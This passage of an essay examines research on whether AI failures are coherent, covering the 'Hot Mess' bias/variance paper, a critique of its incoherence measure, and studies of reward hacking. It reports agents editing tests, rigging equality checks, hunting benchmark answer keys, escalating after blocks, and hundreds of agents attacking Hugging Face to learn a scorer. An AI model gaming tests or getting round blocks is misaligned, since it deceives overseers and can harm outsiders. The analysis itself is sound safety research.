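Critics of edge instantiation could also argue that AI systems fail because they are unreliable, and that an unreliable system is unlikely to pursue any plan far enough to reach an extreme. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in consistent or inconsistent ways. They asked each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

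error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the part of a system's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. *Variance* is the part that changes, such as choosing a different wrong answer each time. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. If a powerful system consistently pursued the wrong goal, its errors would be mostly bias.

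The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, general knowledge questions, software bugs and AI safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts had more variance than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate.

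Model size had a less regular effect. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

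Not all their results support this. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, instead of comparing attempts that happened to be long, slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced variance, in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world usually can't take an action several times and average the results, but it could check its plans before acting.

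The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that the researchers switch between it and the ordinary meaning of the word. A small calculation supports the objection. For the coding tasks, the researchers recorded which tests each attempt passed. If a model fails a particular test in a fraction *f* of its attempts, the error is *f*, of which *f*² is bias and *f*(1 − *f*) is variance, so variance makes up a share 1 − *f* of the error.

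| Share of attempts that fail | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |

If a failure means a deliberate exploit, a model that tampers with its tests in one attempt out of 100, always for the same purpose, would get an error-incoherence of 99%. If GPT-5 had the same chance of cheating on every task in ImpossibleBench, its cheating would be 24% incoherent on the SWE-bench tasks and 97% incoherent on the puzzles, even if its motive were the same in both. The measure shows how often a model fails in the same way, so a rare but purposeful exploit can get the same score as random error.

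The researchers divide bias into a part that comes from the model failing to learn its training objective and a part that comes from the objective being wrong. They believe the objectives in their tasks weren't meaningfully wrong, so their main finding is about systems with a sound objective, whereas edge instantiation is about systems with a flawed one. They worry that when the objective is badly specified, bias from the objective would come to dominate the error as models improve. They also say their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important.

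### Easy exploits and elaborate ones

A high cheating rate doesn't by itself show that models search widely, because an exploit that is easy to find needs no wide search. Most of the exploits in these studies are easy to find. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on one set of ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of their cheats. The researchers had told them not to edit the tests, but it is an obvious method. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues designed most of their exploits to be simple so that weak models could use them too. Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another set of software tasks. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

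These results are a problem for critics who rely on early stopping. If the exploit is among the first few ideas, an agent that stops as soon as something works will choose it. The results are less of a problem for critics who say that models consider only familiar plans, because programmers have been editing tests to make their code pass for decades, but those critics can no longer assume that familiar plans are safe.

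OpenAI's models used all four of the cheating methods that Zhong and colleagues identified, and each accounted for more than 14% of their cheats on the same SWE-bench tasks. In one of the less obvious methods, the program counts how many times a test has called it and changes its answer accordingly. In another, it returns an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Making the tests read-only stops a model from editing them, but not from using these two methods. Completely hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

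Rogero finds that agents often escalate when developers close off an easy exploit. When Qwen's developers blocked commands that gave agents access to solutions, some agents tried to reach the solutions with other commands. In a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key, succeeding in two attempts and failing in 16. Rogero also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman on which models that didn't exploit the standard tasks sometimes exploited harder versions. Simon expected similar behavior from an agent that finds nothing satisfactory.

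An agent's persistence affects how likely it is to find an exploit. Suppose one idea in ten is an easy exploit and one in 1,000 is an elaborate one. An agent that stops at its first success will probably find the easy exploit within ten ideas and never use the elaborate one. If developers remove the easy exploit, an agent that gives up after ten ideas has a 1% chance of finding the elaborate one, while an agent that tries 1,000 ideas has a 63% chance. Fixing easy flaws therefore works well against agents that give up early but much less well against persistent ones, which developers want for long, difficult tasks.

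The most serious known case happened in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were communicating with each other during a test joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face, seemingly to learn how the test's scorer worked. This was not a familiar shortcut, and hundreds of agents working toward one aim for days is hard to describe as a series of random errors. A single incident can't show how often such things happen, or whether a more capable model would have been more likely to take part. But the limits on each agent's time and computing power didn't keep the group close to ordinary behavior.
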